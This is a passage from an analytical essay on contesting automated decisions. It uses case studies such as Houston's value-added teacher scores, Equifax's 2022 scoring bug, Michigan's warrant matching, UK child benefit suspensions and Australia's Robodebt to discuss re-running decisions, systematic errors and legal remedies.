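Even a willing operator may be unable to re-run one person's case. From 2011 to 2016, Houston's school district evaluated teachers partly by their "value added", a statistical estimate of each teacher's contribution to students' progress on standardized tests. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that teachers could lose their jobs over these evaluations.

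Seven teachers and their union sued in 2014. The software company SAS calculated the scores and treated its code, equations and underlying data as trade secrets. According to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage, the district never audited the scores and conceded that teachers could not replicate them. Teachers did get lists of the students linked to them, so a teacher could notice a child she had never taught, but she couldn't work out how that child had affected her score.

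She also could not expect the district to fix it. Teachers had asked the district why it could not recalculate their scores, and the court quoted its answer in a passage that the education historian Diane Ravitch (2017) reproduces. The district said that changing one teacher's information would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district. It would have to pay for the analysis again, and every other teacher's score might change.

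A much simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a district has four teachers, and each teacher's score is her students' average progress minus the district average. Teacher B's students gained 6 points, but the records mistakenly show only 2.

| Teacher | Recorded progress | Original score | Correct progress | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 6 | +1 |
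| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| D | 5 | +1 | 5 | 0 |

Correcting B's record raises the district average from 4 to 5, which lowers everyone else's score by a point. If the district dismisses teachers who score −1 or less, it will now keep B and dismiss C instead, even though C's own record hasn't changed.

The effect on other teachers would usually be much smaller in a large district. With 4,000 teachers, the same correction would move the average by only 0.001. The district could recalculate B's score against the old average, leave the other scores unchanged, and be almost exactly right. Real value-added models are more complicated, and teachers who share students may affect each other's scores more strongly. But an approximate correction would still be much better for B than none.

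This shortcut would not solve the problem that most concerned the court. The accuracy of each teacher's score depended on the accuracy of all the others. To be sure that her own score was right, a teacher would need everyone's data, and she could not realistically demand the test results of every child in Houston. Checking a comparative score therefore mostly requires data about other people.

In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers continue with their claim that the school district had denied them due process. Courthouse News quotes the judge's observation that a score could be wrong for many reasons, from data-entry mistakes to glitches in the code. The case settled in October 2017, before a final judgment. Under the settlement, which the union announced in a press release republished by Ravitch, the school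 district could keep calculating value-added scores but agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge.

### Correct data and a wrong score

In 2022, a coding error at Equifax produced wrong credit scores from correct files. On March 17 the company changed the code on a server that calculated the scores. According to the CFPB, some features used in a score depend on dates, such as whether a person has been 60 days late on a credit card. The new code calculated these from a fixed date instead of the current one, and Equifax took about three weeks to fix it.

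Suppose a model counts late payments from the past 24 months, and a woman who paid late on February 1, 2020 applies for a loan on April 1, 2022. The late payment is 26 months old, so the model should ignore it. But if the code still uses January 1, 2022 as the current date, it calculates the payment's age as 23 months, and the payment lowers her score. Her file is accurate, and the model would have scored her correctly if the code had calculated the payment's age correctly.

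More than 600,000 people received scores that were at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were too low by 25 points or more. Equifax (2022) stressed that the problem did not affect the information in credit reports. An applicant who checked her report would therefore have found every entry correct and concluded that her low score was deserved, and disputing the report could not have fixed the score.

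The software had misapplied a rule, which the proposal treats as a checkable ground, but only people at Equifax could check it. The company identified the affected scores by comparing those it had sold with those the correct code would have produced. It then sent updated scores to lenders, and the television station WHEC reported that lenders compensated customers at Equifax's expense. An operator can therefore re-run decisions on a large scale, at least for conventional credit scores, if it still has the inputs and a strong enough reason to do it.

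It is less clear how many decisions changed. Equifax said only a small number of people might have received a different answer, while the CFPB found that thousands might have been offered worse terms. Both can be true, because a few thousand is a small share of the people affected. A lender would have to apply its rules to the corrected score to know whether a particular refusal should have been an approval.

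The people affected also sued. Equifax asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that credit scores fall outside the relevant provisions of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to the legal news service Law360. Law360 also reported that in September 2023 the judge rejected a negligence claim but let the claim under the Act proceed. In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million, which the plaintiffs' lawyers called the largest settlement ever under the Act, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026).

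Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports about four million class members. The $100 million comes to $25 each before legal fees and other costs, although those who file valid claims will get more if many others don't. Equifax denies wrongdoing, and the court will not consider final approval until January 22, 2027, according to the personal finance magazine Kiplinger. Because payments will not depend on whether someone lost a loan, the settlement avoids four million separate arguments about materiality, but it will probably leave a person who lost a mortgage with very little.

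### Showing people their record

The easiest remedy, and the one Huang and Grote prefer in Aisha's case, is for the bank to confirm her record with her. The bank could do this without revealing anything about the model. Confirming records before deciding would also prevent some refusals that people would otherwise have to contest.

But people can confirm only what they know and understand. Aisha knows whether she has a car loan, but she may not know how the bank defines "recurring debt", and she could not spot a fault like Equifax's unless the bank also showed her the features it calculated from her file. Rodríguez could see his answers and still needed to know how the wrong one had affected his score.

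### What-if queries

Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people some access to the model itself, as do Huang and Grote. In a what-if query, a person enters a different set of facts and sees what the model would have produced. Freiesleben and colleagues would let the person choose a limited set of relevant inputs and see the estimate for each one. With such a query, Rodríguez could have changed the wrong answer and compared the two scores in a few seconds.

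A person who already knows what is wrong needs only one query, containing all the corrections, but she needs more if she is still looking for a problem. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose personality test results counted against him. He might want to ask whether a better test result would have got him an interview, and separately whether being of a different race would have. Someone in his position could test the most plausible explanations first or spread the queries across different kinds of information. Huang and Grote also suggest that a case worker who knows the model could help people choose their queries, since they may not realise which of their circumstances are relevant.

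The main objection to unlimited queries is that they can expose the model. For example, logistic regression is a common and fairly simple kind of scoring model. With 10 features, it has 11 unknown numbers, which are a weight for each feature and a constant. Each exact probability the bank returns gives one equation in those unknowns, so 11 well-chosen queries can recover the whole formula. More complex models take more queries, but the principle is similar. Huang and Grote add that answers can leak sensitive information about people, and that technical protections against such leaks work only if the number of queries is limited.

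Applicants who learn how the model responds may also game it by adjusting their finances, and Huang and Grote note that already privileged people are usually better able to do so. This objection is weaker for queries about data errors, because Aisha would have to prove the corrected facts before the bank acted on them. The bank could reduce the risks further by allowing only a few queries per refusal and answering only yes or no. However, a "no" would hide the difference between 21 and 26 percent, which could help her decide whether to keep looking for errors.

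Freiesleben and colleagues accept that access may expose proprietary information and cost money. They reply that the right to contest may be meaningless without it, and that an operator who can't support contestation should perhaps not automate the decision. They also argue that European data protection law may already require something like what-if access. The EU's Court of Justice gave this reading some support in a 2025 case involving the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet. It suggested that a company could explain an automated decision by telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

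The same idea would work for re-runs. A regulator could hold a copy of the model, enter the corrected data and tell Aisha whether the answer changed. She would get the result she needs without learning anything a competitor could use, though she would have to trust the regulator's copy.

### Saving the inputs and the model

A what-if query made months later may give a misleading answer, because the bank may have changed its model since then. If the old model gave Aisha 27 percent and the new one gives her 18 percent on corrected data, the difference could come from the correction, the new model or both. To separate the two effects, the bank has to run the corrected data through the old model. It therefore needs to save the data, the code that calculated the features, the model, the threshold and the date of the decision.

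A saved copy of the old system shows whether the data error mattered, but to find a fault in the software, someone also has to compare the result with one from a repaired version. A re-run on Equifax's server during those three weeks would have reproduced the wrong score.

| | Seeing the record | What-if queries on the live system | Saved inputs and versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez's wrong answer | He had already found it | Would show its effect on his score | Would show its effect even after a software update |
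| A Houston teacher's score | Could reveal a student she never taught | Would work only if the district held other teachers' scores fixed | Would let an independent expert recalculate it |
| Equifax's coding error | Would reveal nothing | Would repeat the error until Equifax fixed the code | Would reveal it by comparison with the correct code |

The CFPB's order against Equifax requires some record-keeping of this kind. For three years, Equifax must keep a single record of each dispute, including what the consumer and the furnisher sent, what changed in the file and how the dispute ended. Before that, its staff had to piece together a dispute's history from several systems. Someone could use the new records to trace how a false entry got into Aisha's file and when Equifax removed it. But the records would not contain her bank's model, so no one could tell from them whether the bank denied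 her the mortgage because of the entry.

If the bank stored the data for longer, it would be holding sensitive information about people it had refused, which a thief could steal. A sensible limit might be the deadline for bringing a challenge, extended if the person brings one.

### Repeating a language model's decision

A conventional scoring model normally gives the same estimate for the same data. Language models often give different answers to the same application because they produce text one piece at a time, usually by picking at random among the likely continuations. Operators can turn off this randomness, but small differences in the calculations may remain. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend slightly on the order of the additions, which may in turn depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference in the total can change one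 word, and everything after it may then change.

A single re-run is unreliable when the system's decision can vary between runs. Suppose a bank's system refuses the same application in 70 percent of runs. If the bank re-ran all its refusals of such applications without correcting anything, it would reverse about 30 percent of them. A re-run after correction could therefore approve an applicant whose data error made no difference, or refuse one whose error was decisive.

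The bank can reduce the problem by running both the original and the corrected file many times. If the model refuses the original in 90 runs out of 100 and the corrected file in 40, the error clearly mattered. A fall from 70 refusals to 66 could easily be chance, because the difference between two sets of 100 runs typically varies by about 6 percentage points even when the correction has no effect. Testing a change that should be irrelevant, such as listing the same debts in a different order, would also help. If that moves the refusal rate as much as the correction did, the model is probably responding to the form of the file rather than the corrected fact.

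Running the system repeatedly can show the effect of an error, but it can also show that the original decision depended partly on chance, as when an applicant is refused by a system that would have approved her in 30 runs out of 100. This resembles predictive multiplicity, except that the conflicting results come from a single model. The bank would do better to run the system many times before deciding and apply its threshold to the average, which would cost very little compared with the value of a mortgage.

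A bank that uses an outside company's language model may also be unable to re-run a decision, because the company may update or withdraw the model. The bank can't save a copy of a model it reaches only over the internet. It could save the exact instructions, documents and settings it used, but these would not be enough without the model. The bank could insist on a contract that keeps each version available for as long as people can challenge its decisions, or use a model it can store itself.

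### Laws that require a new decision

US credit law requires credit bureaus to correct errors in their files but does not require lenders to reconsider their decisions. Some newer state privacy laws require both correction and reconsideration. Under Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, passed in 2024, people can question the result of profiling that led to a significant decision about them, such as a refusal of housing or a job. They can learn the reason for the result and review the personal data used. If the decision was based on inaccurate data, the company must correct the data and re-evaluate the decision.

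The Act would have helped Rodríguez if it had applied to his parole, because it does not expressly require people to prove that an error changed the outcome. A company might still argue that its decision was not "based on" the wrong entry, which would raise the question of materiality again. It would struggle to argue this without first rerunning the decision with the corrected data.

Connecticut amended its privacy law in 2025 to add similar rights to question profiling, but it granted the right to a re-evaluation on corrected data only for housing decisions. A job applicant rejected by an automated system could not use that right, even if her file contained an error. Both states also exempt much of the data covered by federal banking and credit-reporting laws, so neither law would probably help Aisha much with her mortgage.

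Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would require a company to let a person correct wrong data and appeal after an unfavourable decision, with human review of the appeal where technically feasible. Such an appeal could catch errors that a re-run would only repeat. But the legislature postponed the Act in 2025 before these duties took effect and continued to debate changes, so the 2024 text is a useful example of how lawmakers might draft such a duty, but not a reliable guide to what Colorado companies must do now.

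A duty to re-evaluate is also of little use to a person who can't check the result. If a company refuses her again after the re-evaluation Minnesota requires, she needs to know whether it used the corrected data, which version of the model it ran and how close the new estimate came to the threshold, so that she can check whether the error mattered.

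## Wrong data and misapplied rules in welfare systems

Re-running a decision on corrected data helps only if the software applies the right rule. Welfare agencies often use the same software for everyone who claims a benefit, so one wrong rule can cause hundreds of thousands of people with accurate records to lose money. They get much the same letter as people with errors in their records, and usually can't tell from it what went wrong.

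| Failure | Example | What would prove it | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False record | The police list a man as wanted because his brother gave his name when arrested | Fingerprints | Correcting the record at its source |
| True record matched to the wrong person or period, or taken to show something it doesn't | An agency treats a cancelled flight as proof that a mother has emigrated | Evidence that she was at home | Checking the match against other records |
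| Rule coded wrongly for everyone | A program spreads a year's wages evenly over the year, although the law looks at each fortnight | The statute and the program's specification | Changing the program and redoing its past decisions |

In the proposal's terms, a wrongly coded rule is a misapplied rule, and the other two failures are kinds of wrong data.

### A false warrant in Michigan

In January 2013 Michigan began automatically cutting off food assistance to people it called fugitive felons. A program compared the list of people on public assistance with the state police's list of outstanding felony warrants. When it found a match, it closed the person's file, scheduled the payments to end and generated a letter.

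Walter Barry, a man with a mental disability who lived with his mother in Detroit, was receiving $186 a month in benefits. According to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, he got a letter saying that the payments would stop because of a "criminal justice disqualification" and that he should contact the police (*Barry v. Lyon*, 2016). His mother took him to a police station, where an officer took his fingerprints and confirmed in writing that he had no criminal history with the department. An administrative judge ruled in his favour on January 31, 2013, the day before the payments were due to stop.

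In May the state found the same warrant and moved to end his benefits again. His caseworker wrote that "the worker had to follow procedure and close the case again". Barry sued in July, and the state paid that month's food assistance the next day. The police then worked out that the warrant dated from 1989, when Barry's brother had used his name. Barry won a second hearing in September 2013. A year later the state phoned his mother to say that he had outstanding warrants, and she took him to the police for the third time.

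Barry had excellent evidence and won both hearings, but neither ruling removed the warrant from the police database, so the program could find it again. Debts can similarly reappear on a credit report after a successful dispute.

Correcting wrong data at its source can also be much harder than winning a hearing. Donitha Copeland, whose identity someone had stolen, learned that she was wanted for writing bad checks in Kalamazoo, a city she had never visited. She found a free lawyer, travelled there to turn herself in and spent eight hours in jail. The prosecution ended only after photographs showed that someone else had written the checks.

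The trial court's ruling in the same case, *Barry v. Corrigan* (E.D. Mich.), records 4,562 matches in the program's first two months. The state argued that few people had suffered harm, because hearings had reversed only 13 disqualifications between February 2013 and August 2014. But so few reversals are poor evidence that the matches were right, because most people would have had no idea what to argue at a hearing. The letters did not identify the warrant, the alleged crime or even which member of the household had caused the problem, and the state had told its staff not to disclose that someone was on the fugitive list.

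The trial court also held that the lawfulness of a disqualification was a separate question from the accuracy of the police records. Federal law denied food assistance to people who were fleeing to avoid prosecution and whom the police were actively seeking. Michigan treated any outstanding felony warrant as enough to disqualify someone, so even a completely accurate warrant list would have led to unlawful refusals.

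This distinction mattered to Kenneth Anderson, who had a warrant in his name over drugs that belonged to his nephew. He needed oxygen 24 hours a day and could not walk unaided, and the police had questioned him about the drugs years earlier without arresting him. He could not have shown that the warrant named someone else, but he could argue that a warrant does not prove that someone is fleeing.

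The plaintiffs won on the misapplied rule and the inadequate letters. The trial judge ordered the state to stop the automatic disqualifications in 2015, and the Sixth Circuit agreed in 2016. *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process*, a summary by the ACLU of Michigan, which helped bring the case, reports a class of about 20,000 people and an estimated $60 million in back payments. The case closed in 2021, eight years after Barry sued. Nobody had to establish how many of the warrants were false, because the state had disqualified everyone in the food assistance group without making the required finding that they were fleeing.

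### Cancelled flights and UK child benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally must live in the UK. In August 2025 it began a large effort to find claimants who had moved abroad, using travel data from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 people.

The data came mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so a family that cancelled its holiday could appear to have left the country. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, also describes people who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned through the Republic of Ireland. They crossed the land border by road, so the data showed a departure and no return. Many of these records were accurate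 about bookings and flights, but HMRC was wrong to treat them as evidence of where someone lived.

Some records also covered the wrong period. HMRC's 2024 pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the Home Office searched five years of data for the first full rollout. HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had started. As a result, it opened some enquiries about children who were born after their parent's supposed absence.

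HMRC knew that travel data could not establish residence. In the pilot, experienced staff had first checked payroll records and removed people who were evidently still working in the UK. Those staff were not available for the rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers. It decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. For travel to most European countries, it then sent people a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

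The pilot had not revealed the Northern Irish problem. According to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026), an HMRC official told MPs that staff had probably looked at only about 140 cases there and that this might have been too few. But if the land border had affected even 5 percent of them, the pilot would have included about seven examples. It seems more likely that nobody examined those cases as a group, or that the payroll check had already removed many of them.

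By April 2026 HMRC had found 9,010 of the 23,794 people (38 percent) ineligible. Another 14,156 (59 percent) had shown they were eligible or passed the payroll check, and 628 cases were still open. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) puts the share of payments restored by January at over 70 percent, but HMRC could restore a payment before settling the case.

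Even the 59 percent figure is uncertain. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had left. It also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible.

HMRC fixed this much faster than Michigan fixed its warrant matching. Calls from claimants rose sharply in October, and a parliamentary committee raised concerns. The faulty data was exposed by articles in the Guardian and by The Detail, which also published *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October and brought back a simpler payroll check, which led it to restore 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November. By the end of December it had resolved 93 percent of the cases in which it found the claimant eligible.

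The speed has a few plausible explanations. Thousands of people lost money within a few weeks, and each of them knew whether they lived in the UK. HMRC also held the payroll records that cleared more than a third of the people it eventually found eligible or removed, so those people did not have to prove anything. But its formal complaint figures gave little warning, because complaints about child benefit did not rise overall. By April 2026, HMRC had paid only 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

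HMRC says it did not use automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments. A right that covers only fully automated decisions, such as the right to contest in EU data protection law, might therefore not have helped these families.

### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong even when all the data were correct. From 2015 the government compared the income that people on benefits had reported with the income in their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. If a person did not supply other evidence, the government divided the total by 26 and assumed that they had earned that amount every fortnight.

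Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year. He then loses his job and claims unemployment benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Suppose also, simplifying the real rules, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

His income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which the tax office has recorded correctly. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, this is $1,000 a fortnight. At that income his benefit would fall by half of $900, or $450.

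| | What happened | What averaging implies |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $1,950 |
| Benefit he received | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people with steady jobs seldom claim unemployment benefit for part of the year, so the method was mostly used on people with irregular earnings, for whom it was least reliable.

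The man in the example would gain nothing by correcting his records, because they contain no error. He could clear his own debt by finding payslips for the relevant fortnights, possibly from several years earlier, but the division by 26 would still apply to everyone else.

Individual appeals exposed the legal problem early. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government continued to use averaging and did not appeal to a higher level, where a decision would have been public. In 2019 Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. That November, more than four years after the scheme began, the government conceded that it had no proper legal basis for the debt.

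A class action followed, and in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the judgment approving its settlement, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Some of them may have been overpaid and owed money, but the government could not lawfully establish any of those debts by averaging alone. The successful ground was a misapplied rule, although one could also say that the government had no authority to demand the money.

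### Fraud findings and care hours

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013. MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, so someone who worked for five weeks and then lost her job appeared to have hidden wages during the other eight weeks.

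The system then sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account that she no longer checked. If she did not answer in time, it could find, without any human involvement, that she had committed fraud. She then owed the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their amount. Many people learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refunds or wages, after the deadline for an appeal had passed.

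The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings the system had made alone and reversed 93 percent of them. Estimates that include cases with some human involvement put the number of people falsely accused at about 40,000. Lawsuits began in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), nine years after the system started, the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. The claimants succeeded mainly on the ground that the procedure was faulty.

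Fraud and fleeing from the police both require intent. In both of its programs, Michigan compared two databases instead of determining what the person intended. A reviewer could find this defect by comparing the law with the program's specification.

The Arkansas case is harder to classify. In 2016 the state changed how it decided disabled and elderly people's home care hours. Nurses had previously used their own discretion. Under the new method, they recorded answers to a long assessment, and an algorithm sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost much of their care although their condition had not improved.

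Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several of them. The litigation revealed that the software had mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, and that the cerebral palsy error had affected hundreds of people. These mistakes could be checked, but they did not decide the case. Bellovin's *Contestability* quotes the Arkansas Supreme Court's 2017 finding that the state had failed to give proper notice when it adopted the new method. The required notice was to the public about a new rule, not to each person about her hours.

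That ruling came nearly two years after the change. It helped everyone subject to the method, but a state that loses for lack of notice can give proper notice and adopt the same method again. The court also did not have to decide how many hours of help anyone needed to wash, eat and move around, which is partly a matter of judgment. This makes it difficult to state an error rate for Arkansas, even though the software had definite coding errors.

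### Automated claims at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses automation to process disability and survivors' benefits. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), an investigation published on November 5, reports that employees say a tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to denials. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that in July Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, relayed similar complaints from staff.

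Automation may not have caused all of the errors. Katz (2026), in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, links them to the department's push to clear its backlog quickly, and hurried staff would make some mistakes with any software. The employees' accounts are good evidence that the tool has faults, but they cannot establish how often it causes a wrong decision.

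A narrower system at the department reads death certificates and application forms and applies fixed rules to grant benefits to survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. It passes claims it cannot grant to staff. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers an estimated 8,100 grants from September 2023 through August 2024. At least 8,000 had a legal or procedural defect in the decision or the letter, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence.

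But the evidence supported most of the grants. At least 2 percent of the decisions, or roughly 160, led to improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million. In some cases the system had not verified that the claimant was eligible, and in others there was no medical evidence linking the death to military service. Even a correct figure like "99 percent defective" can therefore be a poor guide to how often people got the wrong result.

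Individual challenges could hardly have exposed these errors, since the survivors had received their money. Even if part of the letter was missing, survivors might not have thought it worth a complaint, although the omission could matter later. For example, the law requires the VA to list its findings in the claimant's favour, and those findings generally bind the officials who decide her future claims.

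The VA's quality checks were also weaker for automated claims. Reviewers of ordinary claims checked whether staff had gathered the right evidence and reached an appropriate decision. The checklist for automated claims focused on whether the software had read the data correctly and followed its own rules, so a decision could pass because the software had correctly applied a legally inadequate rule.

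The inspector general shared the preliminary findings in March 2025. That month, the VA deleted the requirement for a long explanation in survivors' decisions from its manual, one of the requirements its system had not been meeting. The deletion removed a procedural defect but did not improve the explanations. The inspector general's staff checked 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors, more than five years after the automation began in 2020.

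An earlier review by the VA Office of Inspector General, *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023), examined a different system, used for high blood pressure claims. Fox News reported that more than a quarter of the 60 claims in the review had ended in a wrong decision. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the low rate of improper payments to survivors may not hold for the VA's other tools.

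A VA official told lawmakers that "the automation will not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. The statement that it makes no decisions is hard to reconcile with the survivors' system, which can grant a claim without human involvement. The automation may never deny a claim itself, but an employee can still deny one after relying on a tool that missed a medical record.

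### Why individual appeals did not stop the errors

| | People affected | How often the system was wrong | Ground that succeeded | Who forced a change | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan food assistance | About 20,000 | No finding of flight in any automatic disqualification; number of false warrants unknown | Misapplied rule and faulty notice | One recipient, then a class action | 2 years to a court order |
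| UK child benefit | 23,794 | 59% eligible or cleared | Wrong data | Callers, journalists and MPs | About 3 months |
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | No legal basis for debts that relied on averaging alone | Misapplied rule | Legal aid lawyers, then a class action | Over 4 years |
| MiDAS | About 40,000 | 93% of fully automated findings reversed | Faulty procedure | Group lawsuits | 2 years to stop, 9 to a damages settlement |
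| Arkansas home care | Hundreds by one coding error, more by the new method | No agreed measure | Faulty procedure | Legal aid lawyers | Nearly 2 years |
| Veterans' survivors | About 8,100 decisions | 99% defective, at least 2% with improper payments | None in court; an audit found legal and procedural defects | Inspector general | Over 5 years, with errors continuing |

All six systems had defects that a reviewer could establish without assessing the system's judgment about a person. This is good evidence that checkable errors can be common and harmful. But ordinary individual appeals did not stop any of the systems. Amato's lawsuit came closest, and it depended on a publicly funded legal service that was looking for a test case.

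These six cases are well-known failures, so they are not a representative sample. If appeals quickly expose a bad rule and the agency fixes it, there may be no scandal or lawsuit. The cases show that individual appeals can fail badly against a systematic error, but not how often they do.

An appeal normally settles one person's case, so an agency may find it cheaper to repay the few who win than to change the rule. Suppose a program wrongly charges 100,000 people $2,000 each. If 5 percent appeal and 80 percent of those win, the agency repays 4,000 people a total of $8 million and keeps the other $192 million. Even if it promptly granted every valid appeal, it would keep most of the money because so few people appeal.

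The cost of a lawyer also makes it hard to contest a rule alone. In the Michigan food assistance case, $60 million divided among 20,000 people is $3,000 each. *Barry v. Corrigan*, a case summary by Ripberger, Ehrenreich and Parker (2014) that later contributors updated, reports that the court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $910,908.83. Nobody would spend that much to recover $3,000, but divided among the class, the lawyers' fees come to about $46 per person.

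A claimant who sees only her own file also can't tell a systematic error from a personal one. An auditor can. If a rule produces a visible error in 5 percent of decisions, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one:

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

The auditor still has to compare the decisions with the law, because every Robodebt calculation would pass a check against the program's own specification.

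Lawfare points out that an individual challenge can uncover a systemic error. Barry's challenge and Carney's ruling in Australia both did, but someone still had to make the agencies apply the lesson to other people's cases.

When a reviewer finds that a program has misapplied a rule, the agency could have a duty to find and redo the other decisions that used the rule. HMRC's payroll check shows that a mass correction can be quick when the agency already has the data. The agency should be able to appeal first, since one mistaken ruling could otherwise change thousands of correct decisions. But it should not be able to end the matter by paying the one person who complained, as agencies can when a ruling applies only to that person's case.

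### Whether simple programs tell us anything about capable ones

Most of these programs compared lists, divided totals or followed rules their designers had written. A fair objection is that highly capable AI would make fewer such mistakes. A good model with access to Barry's file might have found the fingerprint evidence and the earlier ruling, and one with access to payroll records might have found that a parent was still working in Belfast.

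This would help only if the operator gave the model those records and allowed it to act on them. Barry's human caseworker could understand that a judge had already ruled in Barry's favour, but had to follow the procedure. The HMRC staff who suspended the payments were also human. A much more intelligent system under the same instructions could easily have done the same. Greater capability also would not make letters clearer or lawyers cheaper, so the obstacles that claimants faced in these cases would probably remain.

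The objection is stronger about how often errors occur. The rates of 93 percent from MiDAS and 59 percent from the UK come from particular programs, and it would be a mistake to expect similar rates from a well-tested modern model. Data errors may also become rarer if the model can compare many sources and ask about contradictions before deciding.

But a wrong rule may be harder to find in a capable system. Anyone who read Robodebt's specification could see that it divided annual income by 26. If an agency trained a model on debts that officials had calculated by averaging, the model might learn to treat irregular earnings as a sign of overpayment, and the rule would not appear in any line of code. A reviewer could still check the instructions, thresholds and formulas that people wrote around the model. Under the proposal, though, the learned rule would probably count as part of the model's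 judgment, so claimants could not challenge it.

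## Authority, scope and procedure

An organisation can make an improper decision even with accurate data and the right rule. It may have lacked the power to decide, used a system nobody had approved for the task, or skipped a required step.

If a statute lets only a benefits officer stop a disability payment, software has no authority to stop one, however accurate it is. An agency that approved its software for adults but runs it on children is using it out of scope, even if the right officer signs the result. If the agency was required to let the claimant reply before it stopped the payments but failed to do so, the defect is procedural.

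The document that would settle a complaint helps identify its ground. The statute or delegation would settle a complaint about authority, the approval or instructions for use would settle one about scope, and the log of what the agency did would settle one about procedure. The grounds can overlap. If the law requires the software to be tested on children before anyone uses it on them, an agency that skips the test has breached both scope and procedure.

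### Whether a machine can make a decision at all

In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. He asked the office to waive the interest. An official typed details into a computer template to generate a letter and didn't read it before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January, which supposedly included the interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The office later refused to waive most of the interest.

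In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest on Pintarich's tax debt. In their view, a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The official had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but he had not considered waiving the interest, partly because he wrongly thought he lacked the power to do so.

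Justice Kerr dissented. He thought an agency should not be able to disown a letter because its official had meant something else, and he noted that some Australian statutes already let computer programs make decisions. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

A broad reading of the majority's test would mean that an unsupervised AI system never decides anything, but the ruling probably doesn't go that far. The majority called the facts unusual and accepted that the test might not fit every issue. A statute can also give a program the power to decide. Still, requiring human thought can hurt the people it seems to protect. Here the government used the requirement to avoid being bound by a letter in the taxpayer's favour. Someone refused by a machine could use the same argument against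 the government, saying that nobody had decided her case. If she won, an official would have to decide it.

US courts have also considered whether software acts in its own right. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for users. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), the court held that the agent is a tool under federal anti-hacking law, and that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with its help. If courts attribute a machine's acts to people more generally, the main question about authority will be whether those people were allowed to delegate the task.

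### Arbitrators who hand their work to AI

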